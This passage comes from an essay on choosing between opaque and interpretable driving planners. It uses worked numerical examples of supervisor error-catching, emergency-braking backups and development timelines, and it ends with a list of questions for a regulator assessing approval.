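Crook and colleagues describe development as a series of steps during which the existing system keeps causing harm, and the team tries to keep the total harm low. Suppose a human-driven fleet injures 10 people a month. An opaque planner would be ready in 6 months and reduce this to 5. An interpretable planner would take 12 months but reduce it to 4, because engineers could find and repair more of its faults. The opaque planner would lead to fewer total injuries until 42 months after development starts, when both totals would reach 240. If the company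 could develop both, launching the opaque planner at month 6 and replacing it at month 12, the total by month 42 would be 210.

In their proposal, a team weights performance and explainability by risk. They count financial and reputational risks alongside moral ones. A company needs to consider all of these, but adding them together could let it offset injuries to pedestrians against its own savings, so an assessor acting for the public should count injuries separately.

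### When a supervisor can catch errors

Fazelpour objects that London overlooks the person who works with the model. An example with invented figures shows how that person can make up for a less accurate model. A black box is wrong in 1.0% of cases, and its supervisor catches 10% of the errors. An interpretable model is wrong in 1.3% of cases, but its supervisor understands it better and catches 40% of the errors. The table shows the results for 100,000 decisions.

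| | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Errors the supervisor catches | 100 | 520 |
| Errors that remain | 900 | 780 |
| Correct decisions the supervisor wrongly overrides | 0 | 200 |
| Total wrong outcomes | 900 | 980 |

If the supervisor only corrects errors, the interpretable model leads to fewer wrong outcomes, 0.78% compared with 0.90%. The two systems have the same rate of wrong outcomes when the interpretable model's supervisor catches about 31% of its errors, since 1.3 × (1 − 0.31) is about 0.90.

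A supervisor who feels able to judge the model may also overrule it when it is right. If this happens in 0.2% of all cases, the interpretable system's total error rate rises to 0.98%, which is again higher than the black box's. The supervisor would then have to catch about 46% of the interpretable model's errors to match the black box. This assumes that nobody wrongly overrules the black box. If its supervisor did so equally often, the interpretable system would again have the lower error rate.

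The kind of error also matters. A wrongful override might only cause a needless stop. If it does half as much harm as one of the model's errors, the interpretable system's total error rate falls to the equivalent of 0.88%, slightly better than the black box's.

The 40% is the weakest figure, because explanations in experiments often failed to help people reject wrong advice. Grote and Buchholz are therefore cautious about claims that a person with an interpretable model will outperform a better black box. The supervisor's attention may also depend on the system's accuracy. Buijsman cites a study by Dell'Acqua (2022) of 181 professional recruiters, in which those helped by an AI with 85% accuracy did worse than those helped by one with 75%, apparently because they made less effort. If the black box's supervisor stopped paying attention and caught no errors, the black box would produce 1,000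 wrong outcomes, more than the interpretable system even with its wrongful overrides.

### When nobody can intervene

In a driverless car with no remote operator able to act in time, both catch rates are zero, so the black box has 1,000 wrong outcomes and the interpretable model has 1,300. An explanation can make up the difference only by helping engineers improve the system between versions.

Suppose each update removes 15% of the interpretable model's remaining errors but only 5% of the black box's. After two updates, the interpretable model is still slightly worse, with an error rate of 0.94% against 0.90%. After three, it is better, at 0.80% against 0.86%. If engineers make these updates in simulation before release, nobody is hurt while the interpretable model catches up. If they release each version on public roads, and each version drives the same distance, the interpretable model's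 total errors don't fall below the black box's until the seventh version.

Those rates are invented too, and the real gap may be smaller. Buijsman admits that even when engineers know why a network fails, they often can do little to repair it except retrain it. Engineers can also use post-hoc methods to find faults in the black box, which would raise its rate above 5%.

When explanations help only during development, engineers can study one model and deploy another in the vehicle. A team could train an interpretable model, use it to find mislabelled or missing data, and then train a black box on the corrected data. This would preserve the black box's accuracy, but it would not reveal faults that only the black box has, such as a dependence on shadows.

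### Does a verified backup remove the need to choose?

Buijsman proposes giving opaque AI a role that doesn't determine the final decision. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each case independently, and patients went for further tests if either found something suspicious. The AI made screening more sensitive, but doctors still made the diagnosis from tests they understood.

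A car has no time for further tests. The closest equivalent is to pair an opaque planner with a separate emergency system simple enough for engineers to verify, such as one that brakes whenever an object is within stopping distance. If this backup prevented 90% of either planner's errors in the earlier example, 100 would remain for the opaque planner and 130 for the interpretable one, a difference of 30 instead of 300. Choosing the interpretable planner would therefore sacrifice much less accuracy, though there would also be fewer errors for explanations to prevent.

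How much the backup helps depends on how often it works when the planner fails. Suppose each misses 10% of hazards. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of hazards get past both, but if they depend on the same camera and miss the same hazards, 10% do. Engineers therefore need to verify what the backup can detect as well as its braking rule.

Emergency braking also can't correct every error. It doesn't help an ambulance stuck behind a car that has stopped in the wrong place, and a sudden stop on a motorway may cause a crash. A backup can also hide a fault, as it did in the cyclist test on Motional's track, so companies should record every activation as a possible planner failure. A good backup may make the choice between planners nearly irrelevant for collisions that braking can prevent, but the choice still matters for other kinds of harm.

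### Questions for an assessor

Crook and colleagues suggest that developers ask what expertise, tools, time and money they have, what kind of data they are working with, and how much performance and explainability matter. Someone deciding whether to approve a car needs more specific questions, and their order matters because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

1. **Is there really a conflict?** The company should show the best interpretable planner that a competent team could build with similar time and data. If it is as safe as the black box, the assessor can prefer it and needs to go no further with the comparison.
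2. **What do the accuracy figures count?** The assessor should convert them into expected injuries on the roads where the car will drive, with separate figures for rare situations. A lead that consists of fewer needless stops may not be worth much.
3. **Who will use the explanations, and what can they do in the time available?** If only engineers can use them, the assessor should give no credit for errors caught on the road.
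4. **Are the explanations faithful?** If the company has not tested this by changing the stated reason or the scene, the assessor should treat the system as a black box.
5. **How many harmful errors remain after supervision?** The answer should come from trials with realistic drivers and include wrongful overrides. If the plausible catch rates lie on both sides of the break-even point, supervision gives no reason to prefer either system.
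6. **Does a separately verified backup prevent the errors on which the systems differ?** If it does, the assessor can choose on other grounds, such as which planner is easier to investigate. If it uses the same sensors or can only brake, the remaining errors still have to be compared.
7. **What would more development achieve, and who would bear the risk in the meantime?** Delaying a car that is safer than human drivers costs lives, but so can releasing one whose faults engineers could have found in simulation.
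8. **Could an injured person find out what went wrong?** If crash records and reruns can answer this, the planner itself may not need to be interpretable. If they can't, the company should fix that before approval, however accurate the car is.
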